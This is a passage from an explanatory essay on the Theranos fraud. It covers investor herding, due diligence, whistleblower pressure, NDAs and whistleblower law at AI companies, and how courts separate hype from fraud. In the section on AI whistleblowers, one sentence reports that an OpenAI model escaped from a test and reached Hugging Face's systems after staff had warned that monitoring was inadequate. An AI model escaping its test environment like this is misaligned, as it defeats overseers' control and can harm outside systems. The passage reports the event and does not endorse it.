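The bad company wins everyone over at the first attempt one time in nine. It gets another attempt whenever the signals cancel, so its chance in the long run is

(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5.

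When investors copy one another, most of what the group knows goes unused. If 21 investors had instead shared their signals and followed the majority, they would have backed the bad company only about 6 percent of the time.

The same arithmetic works when far fewer than half of all companies are good. Suppose only 5 percent succeed, and the potential profit is large enough for an investor to break even at that probability. Two earlier investments raise the third investor's estimate of the chance of success to about 17 percent, and an unfavorable private signal lowers it to about 10 percent. That is still above the break-even point, so the third investor joins in despite believing that the company will probably fail.

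Theranos differed from this model because later investors could see who had invested but not that Pfizer, GV and ARCH had declined. Suppose a company approaches ten investors who all follow their own signals, and it announces only the acceptances. A bad company will get at least two acceptances about 90 percent of the time, and a good one almost always will. The likelihood ratio for two known backers is then about 1.1 instead of 4. A newcomer reassured by a list of famous investors should ask how many others the founder approached.

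The model also assumes that investors have independent evidence, but those who backed Theranos had mostly heard the same false claims from Holmes and Balwani, so they might have made the same mistake without copying one another. A cascade plausibly explains some of the investment, but nobody has shown how much.

### When a small chance of success seems enough

A few investments produce most of the profit in venture capital. Aran and Packin cite data in which about 6 percent of investments account for at least 60 percent of returns. A fund that owns part of one enormous success can recover from many failures, so missing that success can cost more than backing several bad companies.

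Suppose an investor can put $100 million into a company that has a 5 percent chance of returning 30 times the money and is otherwise worthless. The average return is 0.05 × $3 billion = $150 million, a profit of $50 million. Now suppose that a $1 million check would expose half of the bad companies before the investment. It would save an average of 0.95 × 0.5 × $100 million = $47.5 million and, after its cost, raise the expected profit to $96.5 million. The check is therefore worth doing even though the small chance of a huge success already justifies the investment.

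Skipping a check makes sense only if asking for one is likely to end the deal. With these figures, the risk of losing the deal would have to exceed about 48 percent. Even that threshold assumes that good and bad companies are equally likely to walk away. If bad companies are much more likely to refuse a check, an investor who loses the deal has often avoided a bad investment.

Theranos was also too expensive by 2014 for this reasoning to work well. Its investors bought in at a valuation of about $9 billion, so for a thirtyfold return Theranos would have had to be worth about $270 billion, which very few companies had ever been.

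Maris offered a simpler explanation for how Theranos raised money so successfully. He said its backers had moved into a field they did not know, like the technology investors who rushed into green energy in the 2000s, with poor results (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Why Blood Test Startup Theranos Raised Money So Easily*).

### The revenue figures

An investor did not need to understand blood testing to discover that Theranos was selling almost nothing. The SEC's complaint contrasts the figures Balwani gave investors with those in other records.

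| | What investors received | What other records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2014 | More than $100 million | Little more than $100,000 recorded |
| Profit, 2014 | Break even | A loss of $8 million to $9 million a month, as Balwani told potential insurers |
| Revenue, 2015 | About $1 billion | $110 million, in a valuation firm's report |

Theranos's revenue projection for 2014 was about a thousand times the revenue it recorded. In October 2014, Balwani told potential investors that he was confident in the year-end figures partly because more than nine months of the year had passed. Investors therefore had good reason to ask for the accounts for those months. Some of his projections that month included $40 million from drug companies, $46 million from hospitals and $9 million from doctors' offices, but Theranos had no revenue from any of them.

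Theranos had hired the valuation firm to value its common stock. The firm's report, also dated October 2014, assumed revenue of about $1 million for that year. Companies have a reason to be cautious in such reports, because a low valuation makes employees' stock options cheaper. That caution might explain part of the gap for 2015, since revenue for that year was still mostly guesswork, but it can't explain a gap of more than $100 million for 2014, which had less than three months left.

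The financial documents given to Peterson projected a profit of $230 million by the end of 2015, according to the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Elizabeth A. Holmes* (2025). Theranos's tax return for that year reported total income of $1,944,948. Investors could not have seen that return in 2014, but an income statement for 2012 or 2013 would have shown no revenue. Bank statements and signed contracts would also have been hard to reconcile with the projections, and an accountant can read them in a few days. Holmes and Balwani might have forged these too, but investors could have checked them with the company's bank and customers.

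### Research on checking and fraud

The investors in the Gompers survey said that on average they spent 118 hours on due diligence for each investment, called ten references and took 83 days to close a deal. Partner Fund's two months with Theranos were therefore not unusually short. These averages are self-reported, and Aran and Packin argue that they no longer fit the market of the 2020s. Hedge funds and other newcomers had brought in more money and competed on speed, and Tiger Global sometimes finished its checks in days. Some investors stopped calling references.

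In 2024, Jack Fu and Lucian Taylor measured due diligence more directly, using location signals from mobile phones. According to Aran and Packin, they found that investors did less due diligence when the market was hot or the start-up was far away, and that less due diligence was associated with more volatile results. A venture fund may accept that volatility because it can spread its losses over many companies. Employees and customers have no such protection, and they may assume that a famous investor has checked the company thoroughly. Aran and Packin propose that the SEC publish non-binding guidance on due diligence because they fear that strict rules would make investors less flexible without making deals more honest.

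In *Venture Fraud*, Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied what distinguishes start-ups that end in fraud cases. They collected 614 cases involving venture-backed US companies founded since 2000 (654 in a revised version). Among companies that had raised at least $10 million, 1.85 percent had been involved in detected fraud, which is of the same order as the 1 percent starting rate in the earlier calculations about secrecy. The true rate could be higher, because some frauds are never detected, or lower, because the sample includes allegations and lawsuits that courts dismissed.

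Companies whose founders controlled the board were 88 percent more likely to commit fraud than those where investors held or shared control. If 1.5 percent of the latter group committed fraud, about 2.8 percent of founder-controlled companies would, so most of them would still be honest. Each additional investor was associated with an 8.4 percent higher likelihood of fraud relative to the average, perhaps because investors left the monitoring to one another. Start-ups that first raised money in a hot market also later committed more fraud. Governance predicted fraud 5.6 times as well as founders' personal characteristics, such as age and education.

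Theranos fits this pattern, since Holmes had voting control and many passive investors. However, the figures are correlations and don't prove that founder control causes fraud. A persuasive founder can obtain both control and trusting investors, and dishonest founders may want control more. Dyck and colleagues partly address this by comparing the same company at different times, and they still find the association.

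They also found that founders involved in fraud cases later started as many new venture-backed companies as similar founders with no such history. The investors seem to suffer more. Lyu and Shen found that venture firms that had backed a fraudulent start-up made fewer investments afterwards, checked companies more carefully and received less money from their own funders. The firms cut back mainly in the industry where they had been cheated, so honest companies in that industry may have found it harder to raise money. Cook-Deegan, Geary and colleagues (2024), in *Sorry you asked?*, write that the collapse of Theranos dampened investment in molecular diagnostics, which includes genetic tests, though court rulings on patents and changes in insurance payments make its effect hard to isolate.

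## Pressure on employees, critics and reporters

Erika Cheung and her colleague Tyler Shultz left Theranos around April 2014, convinced that its blood tests were unreliable. The DeVos family's office invested $100 million that fall. Employees could have answered many of the questions that investors failed to ask, but Holmes and Balwani made it hard for them to share information with each other and risky to talk to outsiders.

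### Divided teams and trade secrets

Holmes discouraged departments from communicating with one another, saying the company had to protect its trade secrets. In the Metacast podcast transcript *The Whistleblower*, Cheung recalls learning during onboarding that she had to keep certain things secret. An employee could recognize a false claim only by knowing both what the machines could do and what Holmes was telling investors, and few people at Theranos knew both.

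Staff called the room that held the Edisons "Normandy" and the room that held the commercial analyzers "Jurassic Park". Theranos also hid the commercial analyzers from investors, which was much more serious than using code names. Many honest companies use such names, and these were partly a joke about old-fashioned machines.

In her trial testimony, recorded in the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Elizabeth A. Holmes — Direct (Continued)*, Holmes denied putting pressure on laboratory staff. She said Theranos told few outsiders about the modified commercial analyzers because the modifications were a trade secret that larger manufacturers could have copied. That may have been a good reason to keep the method secret, but Holmes could still have told investors that the company relied on other manufacturers' analyzers.

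Employees also signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts to keep company information confidential. An ordinary NDA protects designs and customer lists. A technician who is unsure whether the agreement also covers a failed quality check may decide it is safest to say nothing.

Laboratory directors are supposed to make sure that tests are fit for patients, but some of Theranos's directors saw very little of its laboratory. Sunil Dhawan, a dermatologist, signed validation reports before a CMS inspection without having seen the Edison run an assay, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Sunil Dhawan — Direct/Cross*. Lynette Sawyer, another director, worked off-site and was dissatisfied with the information she received, according to the archive's *Kingshuk Das — Direct/Cross*.

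### Ian Gibbons

Ian Gibbons, a British biochemist, joined Theranos in 2005 as its first experienced scientist. He insisted that results from the company's devices should match those from commercial analyzers, and they often did not. In late 2010 he told Channing Robertson, a colleague he trusted, that Theranos was misrepresenting its technology. Robertson told Holmes, and Theranos fired Gibbons. After other colleagues spoke up for him, the company soon took him back, but as a consultant to the group he had led.

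In 2011 Theranos sued Richard Fuisz, a former neighbor of Holmes's family, over a patent. Fuisz's lawyers summoned Gibbons to give sworn testimony in May 2013, four months before the Walgreens launch. Gibbons was afraid his job depended on what he said. A Theranos lawyer who had been discouraging him from testifying sent him a draft doctor's note that could excuse him. Gibbons died by suicide that month without testifying.

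Ian Gibbons's widow, Rochelle, blames Holmes for his death. Outsiders cannot establish why a person takes his own life, and Ian had also been through years of cancer treatment. It is clearer that he, the company's most senior scientist, lost his position after he raised a problem privately. Rochelle said he had told her that "nothing at Theranos is working". When she made similar statements to a journalist, Theranos's law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, threatened to sue her unless she stopped.

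### Adam Rosendorff and Erika Cheung

Rosendorff directed the laboratory when the service opened. The Ninth Circuit notes that he felt pressure to explain problematic results when patients and doctors complained. Other employees told Holmes and Balwani about the problems as they arose, and the two dismissed the concerns or blamed something other than the device.

At Holmes's trial, her lawyers cross-examined Rosendorff for nearly four and a half days. They argued that his incompetence had hidden the laboratory's problems from her. They could also question him about PerkinElmer, his employer at the time. The CMS investigators who had inspected Theranos were by then investigating PerkinElmer, so he might have had a reason to please them. These were reasonable questions, but Rosendorff's supposed incompetence cannot explain why Pandori and Das, who also directed the laboratory, found similar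 faults.

Cheung was much more junior. According to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Erika Cheung Testimony & Transcripts*, she raised her concerns with laboratory and company leaders and refused to run a hepatitis C sample on an Edison because she doubted that the test's chemicals were stable. She left after Balwani questioned her qualifications and told her to process samples without question.

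Under cross-examination, Cheung acknowledged that she had mostly run experiments and compiled data for others to analyze, and that she was unfamiliar with several regulatory standards and company policies. The Ninth Circuit held that she didn't need special expertise to draw her conclusion. It borrowed the trial judge's analogy that if several toasters of the same model keep burning bread on normal settings, someone who knows nothing about toaster design can reasonably suspect the model.

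### Tyler Shultz and his grandfather

Tyler Shultz met Holmes in the living room of his grandfather, George Shultz, who sat on the Theranos board. He became an intern in 2013 and then a research engineer. In April 2014 he emailed his concerns to Holmes. Balwani sent a belittling reply, and Tyler Shultz resigned. He also contacted regulators under a false name.

George Shultz did not believe his grandson Tyler. In an interview broadcast by South Carolina Public Radio (2022), Tyler recalls his grandfather answering that Holmes had assured him the company went "above and beyond all regulatory standards". According to Michigan Public (2022), Tyler later told his grandfather he understood that he felt he should stay to protect the friends he had brought onto the board. Tyler said he could still lead them out, but George refused.

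He had received a first-hand warning from someone he knew well but dismissed it on the word of the person accused. Mattis, another director, also relied mainly on Holmes for information at first, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *James Mattis Testimony & Transcripts*. Either man could have asked the laboratory director for the quality-control records or had an outside laboratory check some samples.

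By 2015 Theranos suspected that Shultz was talking to Carreyrou. Two of the company's lawyers confronted him at the house of his grandfather, George Shultz, and pressed him to sign papers, but he refused. Michigan Public reports that Holmes also hired private investigators to follow him. His legal fees were about $500,000. He and his grandfather reconciled before George died in 2021. Shultz has said he wishes he had gone directly to the SEC, and that his relationship with his grandfather probably influenced his decision not to.

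### How the truth came out

Rosendorff, Cheung and Shultz became sources for Carreyrou. They had held different jobs at the company, and their accounts agreed. However, Cheung and Shultz were friends, and all three had left unhappy, so a careful editor would not have treated them as fully independent. Carreyrou also had internal emails, and he spoke to doctors in Arizona whose patients had received doubtful results. The doctors had no connection with the former employees and no grievance against Theranos as an employer.

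Theranos's lawyers threatened both *The Wall Street Journal* and its sources. In the summer of 2015 Cheung received a letter threatening to sue her, delivered to a temporary address that few people knew. Holmes asked Murdoch, who owned the newspaper and a large stake in Theranos, to stop the story. He left the decision to his editors, and Gerard Baker, the editor in chief, published the story in October 2015. A smaller newspaper might have given in, since even a lawsuit Theranos was sure to lose would have been expensive to defend. Holmes later told the jury that she wished the company had treated Cheung differently.

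Cheung wrote to CMS in September 2015, after receiving the lawyers' letter. She testified at trial that while she worked at Theranos, the company gave regulators results from conventional methods instead of the Edison. An inspection without notice was so valuable because an agency relying on what the company sent would have seen nothing wrong, while inspectors in the building could ask for the Edison's own records. The review that followed led Theranos to void about 50,000 to 60,000 Edison tests, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive. Some investors testified that Holmes "downplayed" the inspection to them.

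Theranos sold tests throughout the roughly 18 months between Shultz's email to Holmes and the first article. Shultz had to be willing to risk a great deal of his family's money, and Carreyrou needed a newspaper that could afford its own lawyers.

### How much silence proves

As of 2014, no employee had publicly called Theranos a fraud. How much this should have reassured an investor depends on how many employees could tell if the product failed and how willing they were to say so.

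Suppose 50 employees would know if a product didn't work, and each would independently have a 10 percent chance of saying so publicly. The chance that all 50 stay silent about a failed product is then 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. Suppose also that if the product works, there is a 95 percent chance that nobody claims otherwise. Silence is then about 184 times as likely if the product works, so someone who gave it a 5 percent chance of working should raise that estimate to 91 percent. If legal threats cut each employee's chance of speaking to 1 percent, the chance that all 50 stay silent about a failed product rises to 61 percent (0.99⁵⁰), and silence should raise the 5 percent estimate only to 8 percent.

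| Employees who would know | Chance that each speaks | Chance of silence if the product fails | Likelihood ratio | Belief after silence, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 0.5% | 184 | 91% |
| 10 | 10% | 35% | 2.7 | 13% |
| 50 | 1% | 61% | 1.6 | 8% |
| 10 | 1% | 90% | 1.05 | 5% |

These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how dividing teams can be almost as effective as threatening people. Real employees also do not decide independently whether to speak up. A well-publicized lawsuit against one may silence the rest, which makes their silence even weaker evidence.

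An investor can partly correct for this by speaking to former employees, including some the founder did not suggest. The company can release them from their NDAs for that conversation. If it refuses to let them discuss even whether the product works, the investor should give their silence almost no weight.

### Hostile companies and mistaken critics

Companies with working products also put pressure on their critics. In 2018 Tesla, which was already selling electric cars in large numbers, sued Martin Tripp, a former factory technician who had given a reporter internal information about waste and damaged batteries. Tripp called himself a whistleblower. In 2020 he agreed to pay Tesla $400,000 and admitted leaking confidential information.

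Suppose that 1 percent of companies are fraudulent, as in the earlier calculations about secrecy, and that 60 percent of the fraudulent companies and 15 percent of the sound ones threaten their critics. Of 10,000 companies, 60 fraudulent ones and 1,485 sound ones would make threats. The chance that a threatening company is fraudulent would be 60 ÷ 1,545, or about 4 percent. Threats are a reason to look harder, but an observer who treated them as proof of fraud would usually be wrong.

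Critics can be mistaken too. Any large company has former employees who left angry, and some of them misunderstood what they saw. Complaints that the founder is arrogant or that employees are miserable may be true even if the product is excellent. Other critics identify a real problem but draw too broad a conclusion from it, as some of Moderna's did in 2016.

Criticism deserves more weight when it is specific, firsthand and checkable. Cheung's account of the deleted readings met all three conditions, and an inspector could check it by looking for the missing data and asking to see the rule for removing it. Rochelle Gibbons's account of her husband's work was sincere and turned out to be correct, but she had not seen the machines' results herself. A critic's motives matter less when the claim is easy to check, as with D-Wave's test of Kipu's quantum speed-up.

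### Non-disclosure agreements at AI companies

In an October 2026 interview, Shultz compared his experience with that of people working in AI. *Theranos whistleblower says AI lab NDAs are ‘likely illegal’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called the NDAs many AI workers sign overbearing and possibly illegal. He added that few laws govern AI, which makes it hard for insiders to blow the whistle.

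He is probably right about some clauses. A 2011 SEC rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But an NDA that only keeps a model's design from competitors is ordinary and generally legal. An employee may obey even an unenforceable clause, because challenging it could cost as much as Shultz's dispute with Theranos did.

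*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. He risked losing almost $2 million in shares he had already earned, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter objecting that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

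OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in the fall of 2026. It reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research. In an open letter in October, the three disputed their dismissals and warned of a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). OpenAI replied publicly the next day that a thorough investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

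On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three fired researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. The lawmakers acknowledged that OpenAI says it fired the researchers for breaking its rules, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Without seeing the messages, outsiders have little basis for choosing between the two accounts.

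Another passage in the letter is more useful to outsiders because it describes a specific, first-hand warning that investigators could check against OpenAI's monitoring records. Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Months later, an OpenAI model escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

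### Whistleblower law for AI workers

Cheung could report a laboratory to an agency that already regulated laboratories, but an AI worker may be worried about something no law forbids. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the United States has no general whistleblower law for private employees. Federal employees have protection when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but protections for private employees usually cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only people who report violations of the law.

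California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, protects some warnings about safety, but only if the danger is catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would apply the federal employees' standard to AI workers. Someone who feared that a model would injure 20 people would not meet California's threshold but might well qualify under Grassley's bill. The bill would also protect employees who report a danger internally and prevent employers from forcing disputes into private arbitration.

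In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill and extended them to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues, who favor stronger protection, thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. Under either version, an employee would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real. This standard matters because someone like Cheung, who sees one part of a system, can rarely prove what is wrong with the whole system.

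Britain is also considering limits on NDAs. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would let victims of crime or workplace harassment speak freely even if they had signed one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Wynn-Williams on UK NDA Ban* (2026), Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive whose critical memoir the company disputes, called for a full ban that would also cover existing agreements. She argued that the public depends on AI insiders for warnings while courts enforce the contracts that silence them. As Burnham described it, his proposal would not help an engineer who wants to warn about an unsafe model.

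## The line between hype, honest error and fraud

Holmes and Balwani went to prison for wire fraud, which means scheming to get money through false statements sent electronically, and for conspiracy to commit it, not for secrecy or threatening critics. Almost every founder who raises money makes optimistic claims, and many of those claims turn out to be wrong without being fraudulent. Whether a wrong claim is fraudulent depends on what kind of claim it was and what the founder knew at the time.

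### Five kinds of statement

Some praise, such as calling a product revolutionary, is too vague to be true or false. US courts call it puffery and generally do not treat it as fraud, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. An example is the line "one tiny drop changes everything", which the Ninth Circuit quotes at the start of its opinion on Theranos.

A sincere forecast is one that the speaker believes and has some grounds for. It can be badly wrong and still be honest. A forecast with no basis can mislead people even when it uses the same words, because an investor who hears "we expect $100 million in revenue" will assume the speaker has a reason for the figure. The Supreme Court made this point about opinions in *Omnicare*, a 2015 case on share offerings. One of its examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never consulted a lawyer.

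A false statement of present fact is one that somebody with access could have disproved when it was made. A misleading omission leaves out something that changes the meaning of what the speaker did say. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court contrasted a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. The second child has told a half-truth. Silence like the first child's is usually lawful unless the speaker has a duty to disclose.

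| Kind of statement | Example from Theranos |
|---|---|
| Vague praise | One tiny drop changes everything |
| Sincere forecast | The miniLab will one day combine several testing methods |
| Forecast with no basis | Theranos will have $140 million in revenue in 2014 |
| False statement of present fact | The military uses the analyzer on evacuation helicopters |
| Misleading omission | Walgreens plans to expand the service (with no mention of its conditions) |

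Hype is promotion that raises expectations above what the evidence supports. It can take any of these forms, so calling a statement hype does not settle whether it is lawful.

When the SEC announced its charges in 2018, Jina Choi, who ran its San Francisco office, said innovators must tell investors the truth about "what their technology can do today", not only what they hope it might do someday. Her distinction fits Holmes and Balwani's claims about the miniLab analyzer well, because they described its intended abilities as if it already had them. It is harder to apply to forecasts, which concern the future but are based on facts the speaker already has.

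Two forecasts that Theranos gave the DeVos family's office, RDV, in October 2014 illustrate the difficulty of telling honest error from fraud. One was for $140 million in revenue for 2014, but actual revenue was only $150,000, according to the prosecutors' filing *United States' Opposition to Appellant's Motion for Release Pending Appeal* (Hinds, Yelovich and Volkar, 2023). Holmes's lawyer suggested that an accounting error could explain the projections, according to Fox Business' *The Elizabeth Holmes trial*. But Holmes received weekly updates on the company's finances, and an error of that size would have been hard to miss in them.

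The other forecast, that Theranos would be in 900 Walgreens stores by 2015, is harder to judge. In March 2014 Walgreens set a goal of 2,500 stores over two years, and in September it told Holmes that the partnership was making great progress. But in August Balwani had forwarded her an email in which Walgreens executives said they would not expand beyond a few dozen stores unless far fewer customers needed a needle in the arm. Holmes may have had some grounds for expecting growth, but RDV needed to know about that condition.

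### Materiality and intent

A false statement amounts to fraud only if it is material, meaning that it could influence the decision to hand over money. A founder's lie about her hobbies would rarely qualify. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. Suppose a company is worth $9 billion, half of that value depends on an expansion, and a partner's doubts create a 20 percent chance that the expansion will stop. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × $9 billion = $900 million. A reasonable investor would want to know about the doubts, even though the expansion will probably go ahead.

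Prosecutors do not have to prove that the victim was careful. In his rebuttal at Holmes's trial, prosecutor John Bostic told jurors that an investor's negligence had "nothing to do with your verdict", according to The Almanac (2021). In 2025, the Ninth Circuit rejected arguments based on investors' negligence in another case, *United States v. Rice* (reproduced by Hall Approved). RDV was careless to risk $100 million without consulting outside scientists, but that did not excuse anyone who lied to it.

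Intent separates fraud from honest error. In his closing argument, reported by The Almanac, the prosecutor Jeffrey Schenk acknowledged that proving Holmes's statements were false was not enough. The government also had to prove that she knew they were false and meant to deceive. A defendant who sincerely believed her statements acted in good faith and is not guilty.

A founder who lies for her venture is not acting in good faith, even if she believes in it. If she forges a contract to keep her company alive, she has obtained her investors' money by deception, even if she fully expects to make them rich. In *Kousisis* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that prosecutors need not show that a defendant meant the victim to lose money overall. The SEC's civil cases are easier to prove than criminal ones because the agency only has to show that its account is probably true, and some of the rules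 it enforces cover careless misstatements as well as deliberate ones.

### Holmes's defense

Lance Wade, one of Holmes's lawyers, told the jury in his opening statement that "failure is not a crime" (Godoy, 2021). He was right about the law, and the defense had evidence that Holmes believed in the technology.

*Brief of Appellant Elizabeth A. Holmes* (Cline, Downey and colleagues, 2023), written by her lawyers, sets out much of what Holmes was told about Theranos's technology. In 2010 the research team told her that the miniLab would be able to perform any test outside a traditional laboratory. That year a senior scientist also told her the data showed that its capabilities were "fully equivalent" to a laboratory's. In 2012 Daniel Young, the head of research, told her that the company's own tests covered more than 1,000 billing codes. Johns Hopkins, which reviewed the technology for Walgreens,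 called it "novel and sound". A chief executive cannot repeat her scientists' experiments and has to rely on what they tell her.

Holmes's lawyers also argued that much of the bad news went to other people. Rosendorff, the laboratory director, reported to Balwani, and Cheung never took her concerns to Holmes. Balwani told the SEC that he "owned" the company's financial model. When Holmes told investors about hundreds of tests, the defense said, she was describing what the miniLab would do, so the Edison's failures did not show that she was lying. Fortune (2022) quotes her lawyers as saying that investors "were focused on the long-term goals of the company". Those investors had also signed statements acknowledging that the shares were highly speculative.

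Holmes never sold a share. Her lawyer Kevin Downey said in closing arguments that "crooks cash out," whereas she had stayed until the end because she believed in the technology. Keeping her shares is good evidence that she expected Theranos to succeed, but weak evidence that she was truthful, because a founder who lies to gain time for a product she believes in would also keep them.

The argument about the miniLab has two weaknesses. According to The Mercury News' *Elizabeth Holmes tries and fails to get jury's fraud verdict thrown out* (2022), prosecutor Kelly Volkar pointed out that the written materials for investors "bounced back and forth" between the two machines without distinguishing them. The miniLab also could not do what Holmes described. Fabrizio Bonanni, a former Theranos director who testified for the defense, said that even in 2016 it would not have been accurate to claim the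 company could run about 200 assays on its device.

Holmes was less isolated from bad news than her lawyers suggested. Tyler Shultz had emailed her his concerns in April 2014, and Rosendorff testified that he had told her about the laboratory's problems while she was raising money. The Ninth Circuit noted that Balwani had accepted responsibility for his financial model but not for the projections that investors received.

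Judge Davila wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Release Pending Appeal* (2023) that several of the misrepresentations "do not turn on whether the technology worked or not". Holmes could have completely believed in the miniLab and still known that she had added Pfizer's logo to a Theranos report. Belief in a blood analyzer also can't explain her claim of more than $200 million in past revenue. According to Hinds and colleagues, Theranos had never earned more than $10 million from the military and drug companies combined.

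### The verdict, count by count

The indictment contained twelve counts. Prosecutors dropped one during Holmes's trial after admitting that they had confused two blood tests in their paperwork. Her jury considered the other eleven but did not reach a verdict on all of them.

| Counts | Subject | Holmes | Balwani |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conspiracy to defraud investors, 2010–2015 | Guilty | Guilty |
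| 2 | Conspiracy to defraud patients, 2013–2016 | Not guilty | Guilty |
| 3–5 | Payments by three existing investors, 2013 | No verdict | Guilty |
| 6–8 | Payments by three new investors, 2014 | Guilty | Guilty |
| 9 | One patient's blood test | Dropped | Guilty |
| 10–12 | Other patients' tests and advertising | Not guilty | Guilty |

Partner Fund Management, RDV and the lawyer Daniel Mosley made the payments in counts 6 to 8. The payments totaled more than $140 million, according to *Theranos Founder Elizabeth Holmes Found Guilty Of Investor Fraud* from the U.S. Attorney's Office.

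Juror Wayne Kaatz said in ABC News' *Juror speaks out after convicting Elizabeth Holmes* (2022) that the jury acquitted Holmes on the patient counts because she was "one step removed" from the patients, but held her responsible for what investors heard because "everything went through her". The jurors scored each witness's credibility from one to four and gave Holmes a two. Kaatz also said they thought she still believed in her technology. They convicted her anyway, which fits Davila's point that many of her statements were about things other than the technology.

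The evidence on the patient counts was also thin. Downey told jurors that Theranos had run more than 8 million tests, while prosecutors had presented three patients and seven results. At that volume, even an error rate of one in a thousand would produce 8,000 wrong results, so seven are little evidence of the overall error rate. Prosecutors might have calculated that rate from the company's laboratory database, but they never managed to open their encrypted copy, and the original was lost when Theranos closed. An acquittal on this evidence does not mean that the tests were accurate, and Theranos itself had by then voided all its Edison results.

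It is less clear why the jurors could not agree about the earlier investors. Kaatz, who voted to convict on those counts, did not explain the others' reasons. Robert Weisberg, a criminal law professor, suggests in Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Bob Weisberg on Guilty Verdict for Theranos Founder Elizabeth Holmes* (2022) that some jurors may have thought certain investors had knowingly gambled or had neglected to check. If the investors' negligence swayed those jurors, they misapplied the law. The altered drug-company reports may also have mattered, since RDV and Mosley had received them. Holmes was neither convicted nor cleared of defrauding the earlier investors.

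A different jury tried Balwani and heard different evidence. He had run the patient laboratory, and prosecutors linked him directly to inaccurate results and to the purchase of advertisements. His convictions are evidence against the common complaint that US law protects investors but not patients. Neither jury specified which false statements it relied on, so Holmes's conviction does not by itself establish that the Edison failed.

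### The case for hype

The day after the SEC announced its charges, the *Fortune* editor Clifton Leaf defended a milder kind of exaggeration in *In Defense of Hype* (2018). He argued that inventions fail unless people adopt them, that adoption often requires continued investment, and that investors need someone to promote a vision. He cited technologies, such as internet television and private cloud computing, that had matured since the research firm Gartner placed them at the peak of inflated expectations in 2011. But he did not count the ones that had faded, so his examples cannot show how often hype precedes success.

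Sociologists have developed a more careful version of the argument. In a 1993 study, *Promising Technology*, Harro van Lente examined how promises about a technology become requirements that engineers feel obliged to meet. In a 2006 review of the field, *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente argued that shared expectations attract money and allies, and help people who have never met to coordinate their work. A standard example is Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chipmakers and their suppliers planned around it, which helped it come true.

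Suppose a new technology needs ten companies to invest $10 million each. If all ten do, it has a 50 percent chance of success, and success pays each company $30 million. If any company stays out, the project fails. A company that is certain the others will join expects a profit of 0.5 × 30 − 10 = $5 million. One that sees only a 50 percent chance of all the others joining expects to lose $2.5 million (0.5 × 0.5 × 30 − 10), so it stays out. If all ten think this way, a worthwhile technology goes unfunded because each company doubts that the others will invest. A forecast that persuades them all that the others will join can get it funded.

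Now suppose a founder falsely says an essential component already works, when the true chance of success is only 20 percent. All ten companies invest, and each can expect to lose $4 million (0.2 × 30 − 10). They coordinate just as well as they did after the honest forecast, but they fund a project they would have refused had they known the truth. Confidence can help a founder eventually build a machine that runs 200 tests, but it doesn't affect how many tests the machine runs today.

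This defense therefore justifies optimism about what a technology might become, provided investors can judge the odds from accurate facts. Borup and colleagues also warn that failed promises can damage the credibility of a whole field. Schenk asked jurors to imagine an honest Theranos pitch, in which Holmes admitted that after about a decade her device could run only a handful of tests, and those unreliably. She could also have described all her hopes for the miniLab without breaking the law, though she would probably have raised much less money.

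### Nikola's truck and Magic Leap's game

In January 2018 the American truck company Nikola published a video of its hydrogen-electric prototype, the Nikola One, traveling along a desert road. In the title, Nikola described it as an electric truck "in motion". In September 2020 the investment firm Hindenburg Research, which had bet against Nikola's shares, reported that Nikola had towed the truck up a gentle slope and let it roll down. Nikola answered that it had never said the truck was moving under its own power.

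That defense treats the video as literally true, which would make it a half-truth like the child's remark about dessert. A viewer who sees an electric truck driving down a road in its manufacturer's promotional video will naturally assume that the motor works. The founder, Trevor Milton, had gone further at the truck's unveiling in 2016, telling the audience that it "fully functions". The prototype could not drive, so this was a false statement of present fact.

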